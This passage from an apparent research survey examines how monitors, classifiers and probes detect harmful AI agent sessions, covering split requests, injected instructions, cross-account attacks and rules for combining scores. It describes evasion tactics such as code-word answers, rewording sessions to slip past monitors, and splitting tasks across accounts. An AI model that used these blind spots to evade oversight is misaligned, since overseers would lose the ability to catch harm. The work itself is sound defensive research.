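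Four of their monitors matter most here. The first reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it. The second reads the full history after every message and rates the overall intent of the tasks. The third reads the same history but rates only the agent's current action. The fourth, extract-and-evaluate, adapts a design from Arike and colleagues (2026), who found in *How Does Information Access Affect LLM Monitors' Ability to Detect Sabotage?* that monitors often do better when given less information. One model call reads the history and selects at least five quotations relevant to how suspicious the agent is. A second call receives only those quotations and the user's first message, and gives the score.

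These are the results with Gemma 4 26B-A4B as the monitor. The catch rates are for thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| Monitor | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: caught | Injected instructions: AUC | Injected instructions: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| Full history, overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | none within budget |
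| Full history, current action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

Reading the full history and rating overall intent cut misses from 22% to 4% on requests split over several messages. Including the history raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 for each of the nine models that ran both monitors. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the catch rate rose from 90% to 97% on the sessions without inserted requests.

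The monitor that sees one message at a time has the more surprising score, 0.904. An ideal monitor of that kind scores 0.5 in the folder example, so individual messages in these sessions must contain a lot of evidence of the attack. The labels confirm this. Claude Opus 5 read all 1,164 harmful sessions and looked for the first action that was harmful in itself, such as breaking into an account. It found such an action in 1,059 of them, and in 636 of those the action came before the step that committed the agent to the final aim. Most of these attacks therefore fit the loose definition of a distributed attack but not the strict one. Session history should matter far more for attacks whose individual steps reveal nothing than the gap between 0.904 and 0.960 suggests.

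Inserting harmless requests lowered catch rates with Gemma by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The drop may be small partly because the longer harmful sessions were compared with the same harmless sessions, which average only 28 messages. A session of 42 messages gives a monitor more chances to raise a flag than one of 28.

A budget of 10% is also generous, because nearly all the flags would be false if harm is rare. But a 2% budget was often impossible to meet, even by accepting more misses. For five of the six combinations of attack type and Gemma's three main monitors (the first three in the table), no threshold met it, because the monitor gave its highest possible score to more than 2% of harmless sessions.

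The same problem affected the prompts from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. When the prompt included worked examples, Gemma gave the top score to 10% to 31% of harmless sessions, so none of those versions could meet even the 10% budget. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Gemma's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised AUC by at most 0.04. It made Qwen3.6 27B's output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered AUC. The prompts' original advantage didn't carry over to different models and to sessions that include tool results.

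Gemma was given the harmful aim when it wrote the agent's side, so its text may have contained hints that helped the monitor. To test this, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful sessions without being given the aim. The full-history monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewritten ones, so such hints probably explain little of the result.

### Rating the conversation or the agent's action

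The monitor that rated overall intent performed barely better than chance on injected instructions. It received the same history as the monitor with an AUC of 0.985 and differed mainly in the question it was given.

Every injection session in the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless sessions, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that rates the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent obeys it, and Gemma gave 63% of the harmless sessions a score of 10 out of 10. A monitor that rates what the agent does next can distinguish obeying the instruction from ignoring it. Asking the monitor to rate the agent's next actions instead of the whole conversation lowered AUC on split requests by only 0.008.

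A second comparison supports this explanation. Pramod and colleagues took one of the prompts from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, added the agent's messages to the input and asked about the agent's latest action instead of the user's intent. On injected instructions, AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6.

The figure of 0.521 shows only that this monitor doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. It doesn't measure the monitor's performance on ordinary traffic, where most harmless sessions contain no malicious instruction. A monitor that reacts to such instructions would raise far fewer false alarms there, and some operators would want to know about an attempted attack even if the agent ignored it.

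Extract-and-evaluate did about as well as the full-history monitor that rates actions, but it needs two calls per agent message. With Qwen3.6, it caught 86% of split requests, compared with 95% for the full-history monitor. Its second call works from quotations, which, unlike suspicion scores, contain the content needed to connect one message with another. But sessions of 30 to 42 messages are too short to cause much dilution, so the benchmark doesn't test the longer sessions where extract-and-evaluate might help most.

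Rewording harmful sessions rarely got them past these monitors. Pramod and colleagues took 40 sessions of each type that a monitor had caught and had Gemma rewrite them, with up to five attempts per session and feedback on why the previous one failed. At most 5 of 40 got past the monitor that rates intent, and at most 2 of 40 got past the one that rates actions. However, the rewriting couldn't change what the agent did, so an attacker who plans the steps with the monitor in mind has much more freedom.

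### Why monitors with more history flag early

In the catch rates above, a harmful session counts as caught if it is flagged at any point. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag falls inside a harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall aim.

In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a deceptive email early in the session. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then uses the passwords people send back, and at message 68 it passes on the stolen data. A monitor's first flag is on time if it falls within the window from message 25 to message 68, so a flag on the draft is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window is 10 messages long for split requests and 2 for injected instructions.

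By this measure, the monitors do much worse on split requests. The table shows where Gemma's first flags fell when the researchers set each threshold on one group of harmless sessions and tested it on another.

| Monitor | Early | In the window | Late | Never flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, action | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Full history, overall intent | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
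| Full history, current action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The monitor that read only the current message raised more first flags in the window than either monitor that rated the full history directly, but it missed more attacks overall. The thresholds came from only 58 harmless sessions, but the order was the same on average over 500 random splits of the sessions. Choosing the best threshold after the fact gives higher figures, with 43% in the window for the full-history monitor that rates actions and 50% for extract-and-evaluate.

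Much of the problem for the monitor that rates intent is that its flags come one message before the window. It scores user messages as well as the agent's, so it often flags the user's request just before the agent acts on it. The window can only open on an agent message, so such a flag counts as early even though it is about as well timed as a flag can be. When the researchers counted only its scores on agent messages, its best share in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

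Most of the remaining early flags are on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them. Eighteen were on steps such as drafting a forged document or collecting public details about a private person, which their labelling rules don't count as harmful because they haven't done any damage yet. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no basis. A monitor with the full history can flag earlier than one that sees a single step because it can detect where the preparation is leading.

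Whether this counts as an error depends on what a flag does. An operator who wants to stop attacks has little reason to object to an early flag in a session that would have turned harmful. But a reviewer sees only the preparation, which may be innocent. For example, companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training. The harmless sessions in the benchmark are ordinary tasks, so the 10% budget is weak evidence of how often a monitor would flag legitimate work that looks like the start of an attack.

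### Requests that the agent refused

The benchmark has one set of sessions that look like attacks but end without the final harm. Pramod and colleagues made these by copying 548 harmful sessions up to a certain point and then having the agent refuse to continue. If the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it has done nothing harmful, so they count any flag as a false positive.

With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless sessions, Gemma flagged 28% of these refused sessions when it read only the current message and 47% when it read the full history and rated the action. Extract-and-evaluate flagged 38%, and the monitor that rated overall intent flagged about 95%.

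Nearly all the flags from the first three monitors came before the refusal, on the same preparation that produces early flags in the harmful sessions. The monitor that rated intent also gave the refusal itself an average of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because a series of requests looks like fraud, its explanation reads like confirmation that the user intends fraud. The same thing happened with most of the other models.

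Some people would not call these false alarms, since the user did ask for something harmful, and Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that such requests are grounds for suspicion. The flags may be useful if they lead to a review of the user's account. But if reviewers are looking for harm the agent has done, refused requests could take up most of their time. If users made 1,000 split-up harmful requests and the agent refused 900 of them at the first harmful step, the full-history monitor that rates actions would catch about 94 of the 100 that went ahead, and would also flag about 420 of the 900 that the agent refused. The ratio of flagged refusals to caught harm rises as agents get better at refusing.

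### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The smallest distributed attack involves two messages, a prompt and an answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. Attackers found they could scatter a harmful question through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that only the prompt explained. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, judging the prompt and answer separately left the system open to attacks that linked them.

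These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another, both of which broke up the question and disguised the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the old pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in light of the prompt as the model writes. Red-teamers, people paid to find weaknesses, attacked both systems. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

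| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the rate of vulnerabilities and refused about half as much real traffic. Reading both sides of the exchange seems to have reduced both misses and false alarms. A stricter threshold can't explain the improvement, because it would have increased refusals.

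The evidence on misses is limited, though. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, which Cunningham and colleagues think made little difference. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the old output classifier did, so some of the gain may come from size rather than context. Two later systems that combine exchange classifiers with screening that uses less compute had six serious vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely.

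An exchange is also far shorter than an agent session. The comparison supports showing a monitor related messages together, which is easy when there are only two, but it doesn't show that a monitor could find two related messages in a session of a thousand.

### Attacks that span several sessions

Even a monitor that reads a complete session can miss an attack spread over several sessions. If a lead agent gives each part of a harmful task to a different sub-agent, a monitor that reads each sub-agent's log separately only ever reads part of the task, as a per-message monitor does in a single session. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the lead agent's transcript, since it contains every request the agent sends. This works only if the operator has access to that transcript.

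An attacker can hide the coordination behind an attack by using several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a coordinating model pass narrow pieces of computer-security exercises to agents in separate conversations. GPT-4.1-mini monitored each conversation separately. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

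The alternative monitor groups each new request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The table compares this monitor with the ordinary one at similar false-positive rates, counting an attack as caught if the monitor being tested blocks any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Ordinary monitor | Cross-account monitor |
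|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% caught, 2.7% false positives | 81–87% caught, 2.4–3.1% false positives |
| 100 | 55% caught, 1.5% false positives | 66% caught, 1.5% false positives |

The false-positive rates are per harmless conversation. The ordinary monitor does much better here than you would expect from the 20% figure, probably because an attack with many requests gives it many chances to block one. At the stricter false-positive rate, both monitors caught less when there was more harmless traffic, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues found that the cross-account monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

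The researchers also spent two months attacking the cross-account monitor. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then leveled off, so further history from the same conversation seemed to add little.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is a collection of harmful agent tasks, each split into parts that don't depend on one another. An attacker could therefore run each part in its own conversation. The paper describes good defences against this as an open research question.

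Joining sessions also creates false alarms, much as accumulated oddities can within one session. Two harmless requests from strangers may look like two halves of an attack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers whose accounts a service can't connect. If ordinary requests keep coming from recognisable groups of users while the attacker has to use new groups, the service can treat a new group as a warning sign and block few harmless requests. But if ordinary requests also come from new groups that look like the attacker's, the service has to treat both alike and can only increase protection by blocking more harmless requests.

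## Rules for combining message scores into one session score

A per-message monitor produces 1,000 scores for the billing migration. To reach one verdict on the session, an operator needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines them into a single session score. In the example of the two storage folders, the usual rule did worse than chance and another rule separated the sessions perfectly.

### Six common rules

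Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores of the $n$ messages in a session.

| Rule | Session score |
|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$ |
| Sum | $\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$ |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | $\max_t E_t$, where $E_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ and $E_0=0$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_{t\ge w}\ \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}s_{t-k}$ |
| Count above a level | the number of messages with $s_t \ge c$ |

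A monitor that flags a session at the first high score is using the maximum message score. In an exponential moving average (EMA), $\alpha$ sets how quickly old scores fade. At $\alpha=0.5$, the newest message has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A rolling mean gives the latest $w$ messages equal weight and ignores earlier ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the maximum of rolling means for probes. Other designs, including the chatbot guardrail in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), also take the highest value of a running score.

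The rules behave very differently as a harmless session gets longer. Suppose the scores are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

A session's maximum score can only rise as messages are added. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score averages 1.5 over 10 messages, 2.5 over 100, 3.2 over 1,000 and 3.9 over 10,000. With a fixed threshold, longer sessions are therefore more likely to be falsely flagged.

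As the number of messages $n$ grows, the mean score settles at $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a fixed threshold above $\mu$ produces fewer false flags. A single harmful message also affects the mean less. One that scores 10 points above the rest raises the mean of 1,000 messages by only 0.01.

The sum grows with session length whenever the average score is above zero. On a scale from 1 to 10, a session of 1,000 messages all scored 1 has the same total as a session of 100 messages all scored 10. Subtracting the average score of harmless messages from every score helps, but the total still differs from zero by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the operator adjusts the threshold for length, the sum and the mean become the same rule. Some cumulative sums have guarantees on their error rates, but they belong with sequential tests.

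The EMA and the rolling mean fall in between. A single value has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ for the EMA and $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$ for the rolling mean, regardless of session length. But the session score is the highest of about $n$ such values, so it still rises slowly with length. The two standard deviations match when $w=(2-\alpha)/\alpha$, so an EMA with $\alpha=0.5$ smooths about as much as a window of 3 messages, and one with $\alpha=0.1$ about as much as a window of 19.

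A count rule, such as auto mode's limit of twenty denials per session, acts only after several flags. The number of false flags grows in proportion to session length. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, requiring three flags instead of one cuts the false-positive rate of a 1,000-message session from 63% to 8%, but at 3,000 messages the rate rises to 58%. Requiring three flags also means that a single harmful message can't trigger an alarm.

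### A worked comparison

Suppose a session has 1,000 messages, and the scores of harmless messages are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rule uses the threshold at which it flags 1% of harmless sessions. In one harmful session, 36 adjacent messages each score 1 point higher than they otherwise would. In another, a single message scores 6 points higher.

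For the maximum, a 1% false-positive rate per session again requires a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per message, which puts the threshold at 4.26. A message raised by 1 crosses the threshold only if its random part exceeds 3.26, which happens with probability 0.055%. The chance that at least one of the 36 messages crosses it is $1-(1-0.00055)^{36}$, about 2%. The message raised by 6 crosses it unless its random part is below −1.74, so the maximum catches that message 96% of the time.

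The mean of 1,000 scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.0316$, so its threshold is $2.33\times 0.0316=0.074$. The 36 raised messages lift the mean by 0.036, or 1.14 standard deviations. To cross the threshold, random variation must add at least another 1.19 standard deviations, which happens 12% of the time. The single message lifts the mean by only 0.006, or 0.19 standard deviations, so the catch rate is 2%.

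The mean of a 36-message window has a standard deviation of 1/6. A session has 965 such windows, and dividing the 1% among them gives a threshold of 4.26 standard deviations, or 0.71. The window that coincides with the raised messages has a mean 1 point, or six standard deviations, higher, so it crosses the threshold 96% of the time. The single message raises the mean of any window that contains it by only one standard deviation, so its catch rate is at most 2%.

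| Rule | Threshold | 36 adjacent messages raised by 1 | One message raised by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4.26 | 2% | 96% |
| Mean, or sum | 0.074 | 12% | 2% |
| Count of scores above 1 | 187 | 9% | 1% |
| EMA with $\alpha=0.054$ | 0.71 | at least 82% | at most 5% |
| Rolling mean of 36 messages | 0.71 | 96% | at most 2% |

The figures for the maximum, the EMA and the rolling mean leave out the roughly 1% of harmful sessions in which only harmless messages cross the threshold. The 96% for the rolling mean is a slight underestimate because overlapping windows are correlated, which makes the exact threshold a little lower.

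Both harmful sessions would be equally easy to detect for someone who knew which messages to check, since the evidence in each amounts to six standard deviations. The best rule depends on how the harm is spread. If the 36 raised messages were spread evenly through the session, no window of 36 would contain more than two of them. The rolling mean would be almost useless, while the whole-session mean would still catch 12%.

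### When the length of the harmful stretch is unknown

The 36-message window did well partly because its length exactly matched the stretch of 36 raised messages, and an operator rarely knows how long a harmful stretch will be. On the same messages, the guaranteed catch rate is only about 35% for a window of 10 and 25% for a window of 100, though overlapping windows would increase both figures somewhat.

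Statisticians study this problem under the name of scan statistics. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) describes the scan as the standard tool for finding a signal at an unknown place in a sequence. The original version used a fixed window. When the length is unknown too, the scan can try every stretch from message $j$ to message $k$ and divide each total by the square root of the length, which puts short and long stretches on the same scale:

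$$S=\max_{j\le k}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{k-j+1}}\sum_{t=j}^{k}s_t$$

A session of 1,000 messages contains 500,500 stretches. Dividing the 1% equally among them raises the threshold to 5.49 standard deviations, and the scan then catches at least 69% of each kind of harmful session. Trying only ten window lengths (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) catches at least 81% of sessions with 36 raised messages and at least 89% of those with a single one. These searches need no extra model calls because they only do arithmetic on scores the monitor has already given.

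A single threshold for all lengths is still higher than long stretches need. A single raised message can be in any of 1,000 places, but a stretch of 36 has only about 28 places that don't overlap, so it has fewer chances to look suspicious by accident. According to *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011), an ordinary scan can detect a stretch of $m$ messages out of $n$ if each is raised by about $\sqrt{2\ln n/m}$, while better methods need only $\sqrt{2\ln(n/m)/m}$. These come to 0.62 and 0.43 for 36 messages in 1,000, and are equal for a single message. The formulas describe very long sequences, so the numbers are only a rough guide at this length.

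Setting a separate threshold for each length closes the gap. Another option is to average the evidence over all windows instead of taking the strongest one. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) proves that simple averaging is optimal when the stretch of raised scores covers a substantial share of the sequence, but not when it is short.

### Gemini probes on inputs of 900,000 tokens

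Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the rules also need testing on real data. The best evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe scores every token of the prompt and combines the token scores into one score.

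Most of the probes were trained on short inputs, and all the thresholds were set on short inputs. The probes were then tested on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The harmless prompts were real coding requests with public code repositories added before or after the request. The harmful prompts had a cyberattack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Short: false positives | Short: missed | Long: false positives | Long: missed |
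|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest EMA | 1.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, sum of 20 maxima | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The short false-positive rates are for ordinary traffic. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, all five were higher.

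All five probes gave similar results on short prompts, so an operator could not have used those results to predict how the probes would perform on long ones. The mean failed because harmless tokens diluted the harmful request. A request that takes up 500 of 900,000 tokens accounts for only 0.06% of the average, but the threshold came from prompts in which the request was most of the text. The attention probe learns to give tokens different weights, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless code tokens still add up to more than the weight on the request.

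The MultiMax probe failed in the opposite direction. Each of its 20 heads scores tokens in its own way, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, so the long prompts offered at least 90 times as many chances for a stray high score. If the short harmless prompts were of similar length, the compounding formula would raise a false-positive rate of 1.1% to 64% at 90 times the length. The actual rate was 82%, perhaps because the short harmless prompts were shorter than that, or because all 20 maxima rose together.

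The EMA probe starts from a linear probe trained on the mean, so the first two rows mostly show the effect of changing the rule. Kramár and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$, which smooths about as much as a window of three tokens. That is close to taking the maximum, and the probe's errors followed a similar pattern to those from taking the maximum.

The selected probe computes a weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging reduces the effect of a single stray high-scoring token. A harmful request is usually longer than ten tokens, so it fills whole windows, and code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute its score. The probe flagged about 10 of 812 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.3%.

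A maximum can still work on long input. A MultiMax probe with the default number of heads had 7.8% false positives. Another probe, which Kramár and colleagues trained with rolling windows and then tested with plain maxima, had 1.9% false positives and missed 1.7%, about as good as the selected probe. Training with windows may have taught the probe tested with maxima not to produce isolated spikes. Kramár and colleagues preferred the rolling version because its results varied less between training runs.

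Training on long inputs also helped. An attention probe trained that way had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to redesign the probe. It started from an attention probe and produced designs based on maxima, the best of which had a false positive rate of 1.7% and a false negative rate of 4.8%.

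### From tokens to messages

These probes score tokens in a single prompt, so the results apply to messages in an agent session only by analogy. Dilution and compounding should also occur with message scores, since both follow from the arithmetic of combining scores.

The benefit of a short window may not carry over from tokens to messages. A harmful request is at least a sentence long, so it nearly always fills a ten-token window. In an agent session, the harm may be a single command, which would get only a tenth of the weight in an average over ten messages. A window over messages makes sense for harm that takes several steps close together, such as removing a review requirement, merging the code and restoring the requirement.

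Token scores also use more context than per-message scores, because the language model's activations at each token can reflect the text before it. In this respect, a probe resembles a growing-prefix monitor that scores after every token.

### Smoothing over a sliding window

Anthropic uses a similar method in a probe that scores exchanges while Claude is still writing its answer. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, Cunningham and colleagues replace it during training with the average of the latest $M=16$ scores:

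$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

A single flag stops the answer, so without smoothing, one high-scoring token could block a harmless exchange. With scores averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens, raising one token's score by 16 points has the same effect as raising 16 consecutive tokens' scores by 1 point each. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average instead, because it stores only one number rather than the last 16 scores.

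The training data created another problem because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the training concentrates on high scores. Rating the opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the exchange later becomes harmful, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

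The test of both changes used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Either change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and both together reduced it most. The test used conversations cut off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how smoothing performs on sessions of several hundred thousand.

Smoothing didn't remove the false alarms caused by technical vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that the weighting still lets one high-scoring window dominate, and that harmless discussions among biologists or chemists often contain such a window. They instead train the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. They measure performance with a version of AUC that puts more weight on low false-positive rates. In the chemistry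 tests, it rose from 79% to 81%, from 73% to 76% and from 76% to 78% for three models.

The gains are small, and the first is within the variation between training runs. The 16-token windows also overlap, so the eight highest may all be neighbours that together cover only 23 tokens, which is more like one longer spike than eight separate pieces of evidence. He and colleagues report that the probe still performs worse on long expert conversations, where it scores sustained technical discussion as malicious planning.

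### Rules tested on agent steps

Two groups have compared combining rules on the steps of agent runs, which are more like messages than tokens are. Both tried to predict whether the agent would fail at its task, so their results apply to ordinary failure, not harm.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored each step by how far the model's activations were from their average in successful runs, then combined the step scores in four ways. The table gives the AUC for two of their datasets.

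| Dataset | Maximum | Mean of the three highest | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, 150 runs | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic, 300 runs | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong calculation slightly disturbs several steps, while a customer-service agent that gives up does so in one step. The worked comparison shows the same contrast.

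The maximum may perform well partly because of length alone. Failed runs tended to be longer in the study's main customer-service dataset, and longer runs tend to have a higher maximum even if no step is unusual. Statistically removing the effect of transcript length lowered the maximum's AUC from 0.79 to 0.68. Tests of any rule whose score rises with length should include this check, since harmful and harmless sessions may also differ in length.

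The choice of rule can make a useful score misleading. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) used the probability a model assigned to its own words at each turn to predict whether the run would succeed. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the mean over all turns had an AUC of 0.73. The first turn alone had an AUC of 0.23, so failed runs usually scored as more confident than successful ones.

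Bouchard and Chauhan found no rule that was reliable across their four datasets and five models. With GPT-4o-mini, using the lowest confidence of any turn as the session score (the counterpart of using the highest suspicion) gave an AUC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUC below 0.5. Many of these could be due to chance, since the datasets have only 50 to 200 tasks each, but for 21 of them the whole 95% interval was below 0.5. They recommend checking the rule on the model and tasks it will be used for.

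### Peak + Accumulation

A designer can also add terms to the maximum so that repeated mild signs count. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes such a formula for proxies, programs that inspect requests on their way to a language model. The proxy searches each turn for fixed text patterns without calling a model, so the search takes microseconds. Corll designed the formula to detect attackers who spread manipulative instructions over several turns.

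The starting point is a flaw in weighted averages. If turn $i$ has score $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}\ \le\ \frac{\sum_i w_i \max_j s_j}{\sum_i w_i}\ =\ \max_j s_j$$

A weighted average cannot exceed the highest turn score. If the threshold is 0.7 and every turn scores 0.5, the conversation passes no matter how long the attacker persists.

The maximum has the same ceiling, which is a problem only if the threshold is above it. Corll also writes, incorrectly, that a persistent attack gets the same average as one suspicious turn in a clean conversation. With Corll's weights, which double from the first turn to the last, four turns of 0.5 average 0.5, but three turns of 0 followed by one of 0.5 average 0.17, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two cases.

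The proposed formula adds to the peak:

$$\text{score}=\min\!\left(1,\ \max_i s_i+0.45\,\frac{m}{n}+0.15\,(k-1)+b\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of turns with at least one match, $n$ is the number of turns, and $k$ is the number of different pattern categories matched. The bonus $b$ is 0.2 if scores keep rising over the last three or more turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. A turn scores 0.5 if it tells the model to take on an unrestricted role, 0.4 if it plants an instruction for later, and 0.3 if it claims special authority or probes for ways around the rules. The proxy blocks the request when the combined score reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 now have a combined score of 0.95, so the proxy blocks the request. If only one of the four turns matches, and it scores 0.3, the combined score is 0.41 and the request passes.

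In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). The false-positive rate is fairly convincing because 10,000 of the harmless conversations are real chats.

The catch rate is much weaker evidence. Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from single sentences in a public collection of adversarial prompts, after sorting the sentences into the same four categories that the detector looks for. Of the assembled conversations, 179 repeat one category, 300 mix several and 100 escalate after harmless opening turns. Repetition, mixing and escalation all raise the formula's score, so the test mainly shows that the formula adds up its own patterns as intended. Corll also tested two collections of conversations from other sources, in which attackers use innocent-sounding language,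 and the catch rate was 0%. Corll considers such attacks out of scope for text patterns and left them out of the main result.

Raising the persistence factor (0.45 in the formula) from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the catch rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a conversation in which every turn scores 0.3 then reaches exactly 0.7, the threshold. Real attacks would be unlikely to cross the threshold together like this. The paper describes the 10,654 conversations as held out from tuning, but its chart of the tuning runs shows the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as that set, and the same results at 0.45. The formula may therefore have been tuned on the data used to test it.

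Sixty of the harmless conversations also contain one manipulative turn among three or four ordinary ones. Corll labelled them harmless to check that the formula ignores isolated matches, and it flagged none of them. An operator who worries about a single successful manipulation would label them harmful.

The formula has not been tested on sessions of agent length, where its terms behave differently. The persistence term depends on the share of matching turns, so a few matches among 1,000 turns add almost nothing. The peak and the number of categories can only rise as a session continues. Suppose each of the four categories independently matches 1 harmless turn in 1,000. Over 1,000 turns, about 53% of harmless sessions would match enough different categories to reach 0.7, even if the matches were unrelated and hundreds of turns apart.

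## Tests designed for repeated looks at growing data

The thresholds in the worked comparison of combining rules were set for a session of exactly 1,000 messages. A monitor meant to stop harm in progress has to check after every message whether the scores so far justify a flag, while the session's final length is still unknown. Sequential tests, which statisticians designed for this situation, keep the whole session's false-positive rate at a chosen level despite the repeated checks.

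### Why a repeated test eventually gives a false alarm

Suppose again that harmless scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the monitor adds them up. After $n$ messages the total has standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so a test with a fixed level of 1% flags the session if the total exceeds $2.33\sqrt n$. If the monitor runs this test once, at a message chosen in advance, it flags 1% of harmless sessions. If it repeats the test after every message, it flags about 15% of them by message 1,000 and roughly 30% by message 1,000,000.

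With enough messages, the false-flag rate approaches 100%. The looks at messages 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on are enough to show this. At each of these looks, 99% of the messages are new since the previous one, so the result hardly depends on earlier results, and the monitor has close to a fresh 1% chance of a false flag. Over an endless series of such looks, a false flag is certain, and the looks in between can only make it happen sooner.

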